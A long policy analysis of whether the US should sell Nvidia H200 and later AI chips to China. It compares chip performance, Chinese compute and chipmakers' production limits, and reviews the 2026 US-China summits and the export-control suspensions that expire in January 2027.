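The Hopper speeds come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Most of the other speeds and bandwidths come from the research institute Epoch AI, and the memory sizes of Nvidia's chips come from Nvidia. Rubin's TPP is an approximate figure derived from Epoch AI's forecast that Nvidia's lead over the Ascend 950 will reach about 17.5 times next year.

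The H200 has about a third more processing power than the 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. It has nearly twice the processing power of the 950DT, but only 20% more memory bandwidth. Huawei probably made the 950's processors smaller because China's factories produce too many faulty large ones. A Taiwanese manufacturer had reportedly made many of the 910C's processors.

TPP overstates the B300's lead for much of today's work. The chip's TPP of 54,000 is based on calculating with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 can't do. Shorter numbers are less precise, and IFP found in December 2025 that developers still trained their leading models with longer ones. In 8-bit arithmetic the B300 is about 2.25 times as fast as the H200, compared with 3.4 times by TPP. The 3.4 figure will become more realistic as developers learn to train in 4 bits.

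### Training a model and running one

In training, a chip applies each of the model's stored numbers to a large batch of examples before fetching the next, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. When running a model, the chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which also takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one fragment at a time, rereading the stored numbers for each, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit.

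If a model's weights fill 80 GB, an H20 can read them from memory 50 times a second. Each token (a word or part of a word) takes one read, so the chip can generate at most 50 tokens a second for one user. The limit is 60 for an H200, 100 for a B300 and 275 for a Rubin chip. Operators get far more total output by serving many users with each read, but the chips rank much the same until calculation speed becomes the limit instead of memory speed.

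An H200 is only about 20% faster than an H20 at writing answers, but more than six times as fast at training. So when Trump raised the limit from the H20 to the H200, he mainly improved the chips China could buy for training. Consistent with this, Beijing has reportedly told companies to use the H200 for training and Chinese processors for running models.

Price narrows the differences further. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, which would give buyers the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese company that only wants to run models may therefore lose little by buying from Huawei, if Huawei can supply it.

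These figures are specifications, and Huawei's chips tend to fall short of their specifications in practice. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. TPP alone would suggest about 75%. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributed much of the shortfall to software, describing the programs for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented.

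### Making up for slower chips with more of them

IFP estimated that a Chinese developer unable to buy B300s could match an American training cluster by buying more H200s, for about 50% more money. Readers can reproduce the estimate from IFP's published figures.

An eight-chip B300 server performs 36 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second and draws up to 15.1 kW. An eight-chip H200 server performs 16 quadrillion and draws up to 10.2 kW. Matching one B300 server therefore takes 36 ÷ 16 = 2.25 H200 servers. At the rental prices that IFP collected, those servers cost 1.23 times as much as the B300 server. Networking costs rise with the number of chips, to 2.25 times, and energy costs rise to 2.25 × 10.2 ÷ 15.1 = 1.52 times. IFP assumed that servers make up 71% of a cluster's cost, networking 19% and energy 10%:

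0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45

The H200 cluster needs about 52% more electricity than the B300 cluster, but this adds only about 5% to the total cost. Finding the power is a bigger problem than paying for it. The 579,868 H200s that Washington approved by May would draw up to about 740 megawatts, before cooling, while B300s doing the same 8-bit work would draw about 490. Power supply is less of an obstacle in China than it might be elsewhere, since McGuire counts electricity among the inputs in which China equals or surpasses the United States.

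IFP called these estimates high-level, and they are now dated because they compare the H200 with Blackwell, while American companies are starting to get Rubin. One Rubin chip has about nine times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H200, and Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell.

How well chips run models depends on how they are connected. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which only some parts of the model process each piece of text. Operators spread those parts over many chips, which must exchange results very quickly. Nvidia's fastest links join 72 Blackwell chips in one rack but usually only eight H200s.

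Nvidia has advertised Blackwell systems as 30 times faster than the H200 at running models. IFP divided that by 2 because the test had Blackwell use less precise numbers, by 3.5 for the H200's slower connections and by 2.5 for its lower price. This left Blackwell with 1.7 times the performance for the price. The 3.5 adjustment assumes that Chinese engineers could link H200s in larger groups than Nvidia currently sells. If they couldn't, experts told IFP, an H200 would typically be 2.5 to 5 times worse value for large models of this kind.

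Huawei relies even more heavily on linking large numbers of chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips across 16 racks, and the company plans a "SuperPoD" of 8,192. In the larger system, messages between distant chips pass through shared links that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published network measurements showing how much this slows the system, so Epoch AI declined to assume that bigger systems make up for weaker chips.

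### What the approved licences add up to

Researchers convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but better memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's licence records imply approvals for 579,868 H200s and about 300,000 AMD chips. If the AMD chips were all MI325Xs, the tariff range and the licensing ceiling put their TPP between 20,800 and 21,000, or about 1.32 times the H100's:

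579,868 × 1 + 300,000 × 1.32 ≈ 976,000

If they were all the weaker MI308, at about 0.66 each, the total would be roughly 780,000. The comparisons below use the higher figure.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in 2026 by the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the most detailed estimate of China's existing computing power. It adds up four sources, measured in H100-equivalents: 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggled chips, 904,000 from Chinese-made chips and 1,026,000 rented abroad. The total is about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

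For comparison, Colossus 2, the US data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, was equivalent to 280,000 H200s as of March 2026, according to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google, the largest owner of AI computing power, had about 5 million H100-equivalents.

| Compared with | H100-equivalents | Approved chips as a share |
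|---|---|---|
| China's total, central estimate | 2.8 million | 35% |
| China's total, low end | 1.8 million | 54% |
| China's total, high end | 4.8 million | 20% |
| Colossus 2, March 2026 | 280,000 | 350% |
| Google, end of 2025 | 5 million | 20% |

The approved chips would have raised China's computing power by about a third, enough to fill three or four data centres as large as Colossus 2 was in March. They would also provide about as much computing power as Chinese companies rented abroad, so large-scale deliveries could offset much of what November's remote-access rule takes away.

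Very little of this has arrived. The roughly 89,000 H200s that Nvidia probably sold to China in its latest quarter would add about 3% to the central estimate. The 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would add 21%, if there are that many.

The estimate of China's total is shaky. A ChinaTalk companion article worked backwards from how much people use Chinese models and also reached 2.8 million, but that result depends heavily on one assumption. The article calculated that this usage requires a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that China uses only 20% of its chips' capacity at any time. At 40%, the answer would have been 1.4 million.

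How much computing power China rents is the biggest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gave a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. At the top of that range, the approved chips would add less than a tenth to China's total.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents, which is based on 8-bit speed, understates China's capacity to run models, though it suits training much better. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, so those chips could do the work of well over a million H100s when generating answers.

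### Estimates of the gap, and why they differ

Researchers who studied H200 sales before they began mostly assumed that China would receive far more chips than it has. IFP compared how much computing power the United States and China would gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports or smuggling, it expected the United States to gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. Unlimited H200 exports would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times as much, depending on Chinese demand and on how much American companies used 4-bit arithmetic. For the export estimate, IFP assumed that Beijing would subsidise purchases by up to $15 billion and that China would keep smuggling some Blackwell chips.

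McGuire assumed that China would import 3 million H200s in 2026. He concluded that they would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029. To avoid overstating the effect of the imports, he used high estimates of Chinese production. He also used the chips' advertised speeds and counted only Nvidia and Huawei, and he thought both choices understated the American lead.

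IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule's 50% cap would allow up to a million chips. IAPS put the figure at about 890,000 and calculated that that many chips would raise China's processing power by over 250%, many times the one-third increase above.

The two results differ mainly because they use different baselines for China's computing power. If 890,000 H200s are a 250% increase, the baseline is at most about 356,000 H100-equivalents. That looks more like one year's new supply than everything China already has, and it is low even for one year, since Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to produce 880,000 in 2026. The 250% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much the chips would increase Chinese developers' total computing power.

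Using the actual licences and Epoch AI's later production estimates gives a result between these extremes. Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 26 times Huawei's 880,000. If all the approved chips reached China, its new supply would roughly double and the ratio would fall to about 12. With only the 89,000 H200s from Nvidia's latest quarter, the ratio would fall to about 24. The calculation leaves out Google's chips and those of Huawei's Chinese rivals, and not all of Nvidia's output goes to American companies, so the direction and rough size of the change are more reliable than the ratios.

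These studies assume that American chips add to Chinese ones instead of replacing them, but supporters of sales dispute this. If imports displaced some Huawei chips, every estimate of the harm would shrink. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gave a more optimistic view of China's capacity to make processors, although a processor also needs fast memory to become a finished AI chip.

### What a lag of two or three years means

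Trump has suggested that China might buy Blackwell chips in two or three years. Total processing performance (TPP) rose almost ninefold and memory bandwidth 4.6-fold in the roughly two and a half years between the H200 and Rubin. If TPP kept growing at that rate, a two-year-old chip would have about a sixth of the newest chip's TPP, and a three-year-old chip about a fourteenth.

Old chips remain useful for longer than this suggests. In December 2025, by IFP's count, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, and developers had typically trained leading models on each generation of chips for about four years. But Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year, which should shorten that period. McGuire notes that the computing power used in a leading training run has also grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate,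 a cluster that is just big enough today would supply about an eighteenth of what a leading model needs in two years.

How much older chips would help China also depends on how good its own chips are. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026), Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 with 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, twice the H200's. If the chip also doubles the 950's processing speed, as Huawei's plans imply, it will match the H200's. McGuire had not expected Huawei to pass the H200 until the end of 2027. On these specifications, the H200 may be better than China's best chip for only a few more months, though it would still have the advantage of Nvidia's software.

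The same could happen with Blackwell. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Huawei chip to come close to the B200, an early Blackwell chip. That date falls within the period Trump mentioned, so by then a Blackwell chip might be little better than one China could design for itself.

The sale could still be important if China bought enough chips. If American customers had received 4 million B300s by 2028 and Washington kept its 50% cap, China could buy 2 million, equivalent to about 4.5 million H100s. That is more than ChinaTalk's central estimate of all the computing power China has now, but less than 5% of the nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia could produce in 2028 alone. The sale would barely reduce the American lead, but it would give Chinese developers several times the computing power of today's largest data centres for any military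 or intelligence use that doesn't require the newest models.

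## Whether American sales slow China's own chipmakers

Trump's warning that China will make chips itself if America doesn't sell them is true, since Huawei and at least ten other Chinese companies already supply them. But it is a reason to sell only if American sales would take orders from these companies and the lost orders would make them produce less. Chinese chipmakers have gained customers while Nvidia has lost them. But Huawei, the largest, can't make enough chips for its existing customers, so losing some orders to Nvidia would probably not reduce its output much at present.

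### Who supplies China now

Nvidia was still the largest seller of data-centre AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports figures from the market researcher IDC. The unit figures for the last four companies are calculated from their shares of a market of about two million chips.

| Company | Share of shipments | Chips shipped, January to June 2026 |
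|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |

Nvidia shipped 44% fewer chips than a year earlier, a fall of about 530,000. Huawei had shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025, so its shipments rose by at most about half as much as Nvidia's fell. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

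IDC did not specify which products Nvidia sold or whether it had counted Blackwell chips such as the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Few of the chips can have been licensed H200s, since the head of BIS said in mid-July that very few had shipped. The brokerage Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to be only about 8% for all of 2026 and Huawei's about 50%, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Bernstein may have defined the market differently, but Huawei gains ground in both sets of figures.

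The smaller Chinese designers are growing quickly too. Cambricon's third-quarter revenue was 3.53 billion yuan, about double that of a year earlier. MetaX expected revenue of 2.54 to 3.11 billion yuan for the first nine months, also at least double, according to 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026). Hygon's grew by 58% to 14.96 billion yuan, though that includes sales of ordinary processors.

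Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT early in 2027 and the 960PR in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Cambricon has published a revenue target instead of a production figure. 郑 (2026) reported in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* that the company aims for at least 100 billion yuan in total from 2026 to 2028. Its target for 2026 is 13.5 billion, so it would need to average about 43 billion a year in 2027 and 2028, more than three times the 2026 target.

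Investors had heard that Cambricon would ship over a million chips in 2027, but its chairman, Chen Tianshi, said the company had never given that figure (每日经济新闻's *明年芯片出货超100万颗？* (2026)). There is reason for caution about its plans, because Tom's Hardware reported a target of 500,000 chips for 2026 and IDC's figures imply that Cambricon shipped only about a fifth of that in the first half.

### What limits Chinese production

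Chip factories use light to print circuits on silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print very fine patterns in one pass. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, has to print its finest patterns in several passes on older equipment. This takes longer and makes faults more likely.

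SMIC has nonetheless improved its process. In April 2025 TrendForce (2025) reported market rumours that Huawei's next chip would use SMIC's N+3 process, and Epoch AI now lists that process as in mass production. It fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the Taiwanese process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

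In 2025 SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC made nothing else, that would be enough to make tens of millions of dies (single pieces of silicon) a year for Huawei's Ascend processors. Each Ascend uses two dies, so the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 need only about three million working dies. SMIC also has to serve Cambricon and make smartphone processors, but Huawei is building factories of its own.

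Many of SMIC's dies don't work, and large ones fail more often because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of working dies (the yield) follows this rule:

yield of large die = (yield of small die)^(large area ÷ small area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's 910C would yield about 18%, and the 400 mm² dies in the newer 950 about 35%. These are illustrations, not SMIC's actual yields, but they show how Huawei could get twice as much working silicon from a wafer by making its dies smaller.

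Production is also slow. SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. If SMIC started more wafers in January, few extra chips would be ready before September.

**High-bandwidth memory.** Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the tightest limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. It estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use memory from these sources:

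| Chips | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | slower memory that is not HBM |
| 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | newly smuggled HBM |

Huawei will therefore have to replace the memory for about 430,000 chips before its output can grow in 2027. It depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. Other Chinese chip designers will compete for that supply.

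CXMT probably has enough money for the expansion. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reported that its third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan, more than seven times its revenue a year earlier and about 34 times Cambricon's. The company credited higher production and a shortage that had raised memory prices. But the figure covers all its products, so it doesn't show that the HBM expansion is on schedule.

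### Is there a shortage of customers?

Huawei doesn't appear to be short of customers. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), it recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce, and it can't meet demand because its production capacity is limited. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, wrote that the company candidly admitted that supply couldn't keep up.

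Cambricon's position is less clear. At the end of September it held 11.67 billion yuan of inventory, more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year. China Securities Journal (中国证券报) took this as a sign that the company was securing supplies for future deliveries, and its prepayments to suppliers had indeed quadrupled since the end of 2025. But Cambricon also wrote down about 500 million yuan of inventory, mainly because stockpiled raw materials were ageing. Chen said the company bought materials based on both customers' orders and its own forecasts. Cambricon may be holding some of the stock until it can get factory slots or memory, and it may have bought some for orders that will never come.

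Large American sales could therefore hurt Cambricon sooner than Huawei. By May, Washington had approved about 580,000 H200s for China, slightly more chips than Huawei shipped there in the first half of the year. If all the H200s had arrived, some customers would probably have put off buying Chinese chips. Huawei could have sold many of those chips to other customers, though perhaps without the 60% price rise. In that case, most of the H200s would have added to China's computing power, as opponents of sales fear.

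This could change as memory becomes easier to get. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. If Chinese companies can then make more chips than their customers want, an American sale is more likely to replace a Chinese one. Supporters of sales can also argue that losing orders hurts Chinese chipmakers even before then, because companies build factories for the customers they expect in a few years.

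### What happened when Washington changed its mind

Huawei made more chips after Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, but the ban can explain little of that year's growth. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder. Huawei relied on a stockpile of more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. Even if SMIC had started more wafers on the day of the ban, few would have become finished chips before December.

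The ban may have had more effect on Huawei's plans. The company intended to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. It had struggled to deliver the chip for much of 2025 because of American sanctions. Bloomberg's analysts thought that doubling production could ease a chip shortage at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*), so Huawei had good reason to expand whether or not H20 sales to China resumed.

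Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China again in August 2025, under licence. Huawei kept expanding, and in September it announced a three-year plan for new Ascend chips and its own high-bandwidth memory, according to *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* in Tom's Hardware. But Nvidia took in only about $60 million from H20s under the new licences, too little to show how large-scale American sales would affect Huawei.

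The H200 arrangement is a slightly better test. Nvidia probably sold about 89,000 H200s to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, after selling almost none before mid-July. Cambricon's revenue still grew 13.5% between the second and third quarters, up from 7.8% the quarter before. But China's market was about a million chips a quarter in the first half of the year, so even these sales would have been less than a tenth of it.

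None of these episodes can show what American sales do to Chinese chipmakers, because too much else was changing. China's demand for AI chips was growing throughout, and Beijing was restricting imports when Washington allowed them. Because of stockpiles and long production times, a policy change could also take a year or more to affect output.

Chinese companies' expectations make the effect of American sales even harder to judge. Washington cut Huawei off from advanced chips in 2019 and has since changed its rules for other Chinese buyers several times. A company deciding whether to build a factory has to consider what Washington might do in three years, so a few months of open sales may not change its plans. The H20 ban may not have changed such plans either, since Chinese companies already had reason to prepare for one.

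The best evidence that American sales can hold back Chinese chipmakers comes from before the export controls, when Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market, according to Jensen Huang. But Chinese chips were weaker then, and Beijing was not yet keeping Nvidia's chips out, so selling H200s now would be unlikely to win back that share.

### Have developers left Nvidia's software?

Chinese AI companies have switched to domestic chips more for running models than for training them. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and returned to Nvidia. The Straits Times reported in September that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still relied largely on Nvidia for training. DeepSeek now plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half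 as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Software explains part of this split. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, to be years behind. Huawei said in September that 5,270 developers a month were active on its AI chip platform, which seems few for a company that wants its chips to run every AI model. But the split also matches Beijing's instructions to companies, so it doesn't only reflect what developers prefer.

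Huang's argument that bans help Huawei improve its software is plausible, because developers who have to use Ascend chips have a strong reason to get the most out of them. Huawei has also open-sourced much of CANN and connected it to PyTorch, a widely used set of programming tools for AI. The Ascend 950 supports CUDA's way of organising calculations, which should make Nvidia programs easier to adapt.

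Easier switching between chips could also weaken Huang's case. The state-run Global Times reported that developers were turning their attention to compatibility layers, software that helps programs written for one kind of chip run on another. If these work well, companies will find it easier both to leave Nvidia and to return. Nvidia would then be less likely to permanently lose customers who used Chinese chips for a few years, and selling them older chips now would do less to keep them.

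### How far behind is "many years"?

Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, offers the best challenge to Scott Bessent's view that China is "probably many years behind". He argues that whole computing systems now matter more than single chips, and that by this measure "the effective gap is narrowing". Huawei can link thousands of chips, put several dies in one package, and design its software and hardware together. It says it has shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems to over 370 customers.

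Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and it is less sure that large systems make up for weaker chips. If Bessent meant chip performance, "many years" slightly overstates the gap. The phrase better describes China's lag in lithography.

Huawei's sales in China are weak evidence against Trump's view. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast of Chinese companies' market share, but they could reach 90% with inferior chips if Beijing kept most American ones out.

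China could also have far more computing power than it does today while remaining years behind. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but four to six times ChinaTalk's central estimate of all the computing power China has now.

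## Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

Trump's "very comprehensive deal" would come out of talks that have run all year, mostly about tariffs, farm goods and minerals. AI chip sales do not appear in the White House's account of the May summit or in Chinese state media's accounts of the two later summits. But the two governments are bargaining over export controls. Since November 2025, each has suspended some of its own controls while the other does the same, and the suspensions expire in January 2027.

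### The truce and the first two summits

The trade truce dates from Trump and Xi's meeting in South Korea in the autumn of 2025. Its main terms, according to Ganglani's *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (2026), were that Trump would lower tariffs and Beijing would in return crack down on the chemicals used to make fentanyl, resume buying soybeans and pause its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that carmakers and chipmakers need. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) also lists a Chinese commitment to stop retaliating against American semiconductor companies. That commitment protected those companies in China, but it didn't oblige Washington to allow the sale of any particular chip.

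In May 2026 Trump became the first American president to visit Beijing since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the two leaders set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and that China would address American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other minerals. China also approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and would buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year until 2028, on top of soybeans.

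Beijing's account of the summit was vaguer than Washington's. According to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*, China's Ministry of Commerce confirmed that farm trade would expand but did not confirm the $17 billion figure. Trivium China's *Beijing, Washington release Xi-Trump summit trade outcomes* (2026) described the result as "a deal about the need to keep dealing".

Just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Bessent said China was on course with soybeans but lagging on the $17 billion, and American officials said rare-earth deliveries were also falling short (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026). The visit nonetheless produced the year's most specific trade results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and an extension of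 the truce, which had been due to expire in November. The extension was for only two months and left technology restrictions to later talks.

The two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These arrangements deal with the risks of AI systems but don't settle who may buy the hardware.

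### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Expectations for the third summit, on 19 November, were low. American officials had said before the trip that they would announce no Board of Trade agreements there. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted about an hour. In his opening remarks, Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers".

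Its main formal result was an agreement, reported in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase the two sides had adopted earlier in the year. Xinhua's fuller Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), reports that Xi asked for a longer list of areas for cooperation and a shorter list of problems, and that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and AI.

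Bessent gave the American account on CNBC the next day. He said one of the trip's major achievements was an agreement that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. Unlike the first version, this one might not cover a single drone choosing a target.

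The Chinese account contains neither version. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and make sure that it always stays under human control. In that account he did not mention armed forces, and Xinhua presented the remark as his view, without calling it an agreement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

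The understanding Bessent described may well be real, since summit accounts leave out a lot and Beijing may not want to discuss military matters in public. But the $17 billion of farm purchases also appeared in only one government's account, and within four months the Americans were complaining about them. A promise on military AI would be harder to check than a promise to buy farm goods.

Neither account mentions chip sales. Bessent called the discussion of trade "robust" but gave no specifics, and on chips he said only that the existing limits would stay in place. He said the spying allegations involving Jensen Huang hadn't come up in the meeting, but AsiaOne doesn't report him saying whether chip sales had.

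On the same day, Trump spoke of a very comprehensive deal and his treasury secretary named no concession on chips. Both could be right, because an extended truce, tariff cuts, farm purchases, mineral supplies and an investment arrangement would make a fairly comprehensive deal without chips. Trump could also have been referring to something he and Xi discussed without their officials, or he could have been exaggerating. Guo Jiakun refused on 23 November to say whether talks on older chips existed, so his response doesn't indicate which explanation is right.

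### What the Board of Trade can deal with

The White House limited the Board of Trade to "non-sensitive goods". Washington requires an export licence for the H200 AI chip because it considers the chip sensitive, so negotiators would have to discuss it elsewhere.

The board first met on 13 November by video, according to MOFCOM, and its working group on agriculture was to meet soon afterwards. Its main business is the tariff cuts, under which each country would lower duties on about $30 billion of imports from the other. China's cuts would include some farm commodities, and the American cuts would mostly cover consumer goods. Global Times' *China, US agree tariff cuts on $30 billion worth of imports* (2026) reports that tariffs on about 90% of the products on each side would fall to most-favoured-nation rates, the ordinary rates a country charges trading partners with which it has no special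 deal.

Both countries are to start the cuts at the same time, after finishing their own legal procedures. This protects each from cutting first and getting nothing in return, but it also lets the slower one delay both. Two months after the September announcement, no starting date was public, and the Shenzhen accounts did not include one.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that it was easier to show results and build trust on farm trade than on semiconductor export controls. Trump also has a domestic reason to prefer farm trade, after Republican losses in farm states at the midterm elections. Negotiating farm trade first may be sensible, but it means that progress at the Board of Trade is weak evidence of progress on chips.

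### The controls that each side has suspended

Washington and Beijing are bargaining over export controls through the truce. Washington's main concession is suspending the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published in September 2025. The rule extends the Entity List, an American blacklist of foreign organisations that exporters can supply only with a licence. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), it adds any company in which listed organisations hold a combined stake of 50% or more, directly or indirectly. A factory owned 30% by one blacklisted company and 25% by another would face the same restrictions as its owners.

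The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. BIS had estimated that the first year's suspension would save exporters from filing just 245 licence applications. That figure probably understates the rule's effect on Chinese companies, since many American suppliers would rather drop a customer than apply for a licence or trace its owners. The suspension makes little difference to H200 sales, though, because selling one to any Chinese buyer requires a licence, regardless of who owns the buyer.

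China did much the same for American companies. In April 2025 it banned exports of dual-use goods to 16 American organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry suspended the ban for two more months from 10 November. Exporters must still apply to supply these organisations, and the ministry decides each case.

The controls on minerals matter more. In a 2024 notice, China said it would in principle not allow exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and would check graphite exports more strictly. Gallium and germanium are used in chips, radar and infrared equipment, and antimony is used in ammunition. In November 2025 China suspended this part of the notice for a year. On 24 November 2026, four days before the ban would have returned, China's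 commerce ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China still bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes, under a part of the same notice that it never suspended. American arms makers therefore gain less from the truce than civilian manufacturers do.

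Here is how things stood in early December:

| Measure | Latest step | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| Trade truce | Extended in September | 10 January 2027 |
| American Affiliates Rule | Suspended again on 9 November | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese controls on 16 American organisations | Suspended again from 10 November | About 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | Suspended again from 28 November | 27 January 2027 |
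| Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods from each side | Agreed in September | No starting date announced |
| American remote-access rule | In force since 19 November | Public comments close on 19 January 2027 |

The minerals suspension lasts 17 days longer than the truce. This does not appear to be a signal, because the original suspension also ended 17 days after the original truce, and MOFCOM just added two months. Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) said that the new date roughly matched the truce's.

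These dates put pressure on both governments because the rules are only suspended. If officials do nothing, the Affiliates Rule will return on 10 January and the minerals ban at the end of that month, which could restart the dispute.

Suspending a ban also does not guarantee deliveries. Where officials still review each application, as they do for the 16 American organisations, they can approve sales slowly without formally breaking the truce. American officials can do the same with chip licences. This makes it hard for either side to show that the other has cheated. The American complaints about rare earths in September may have been partly about slow approvals.

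### What each side could offer

A promise from Washington to keep selling older chips would give Beijing little new, because BIS already licenses the H200 for sale to China and Beijing has kept most of those chips out. Any concession would more likely come from China, which could agree to let more of them in.

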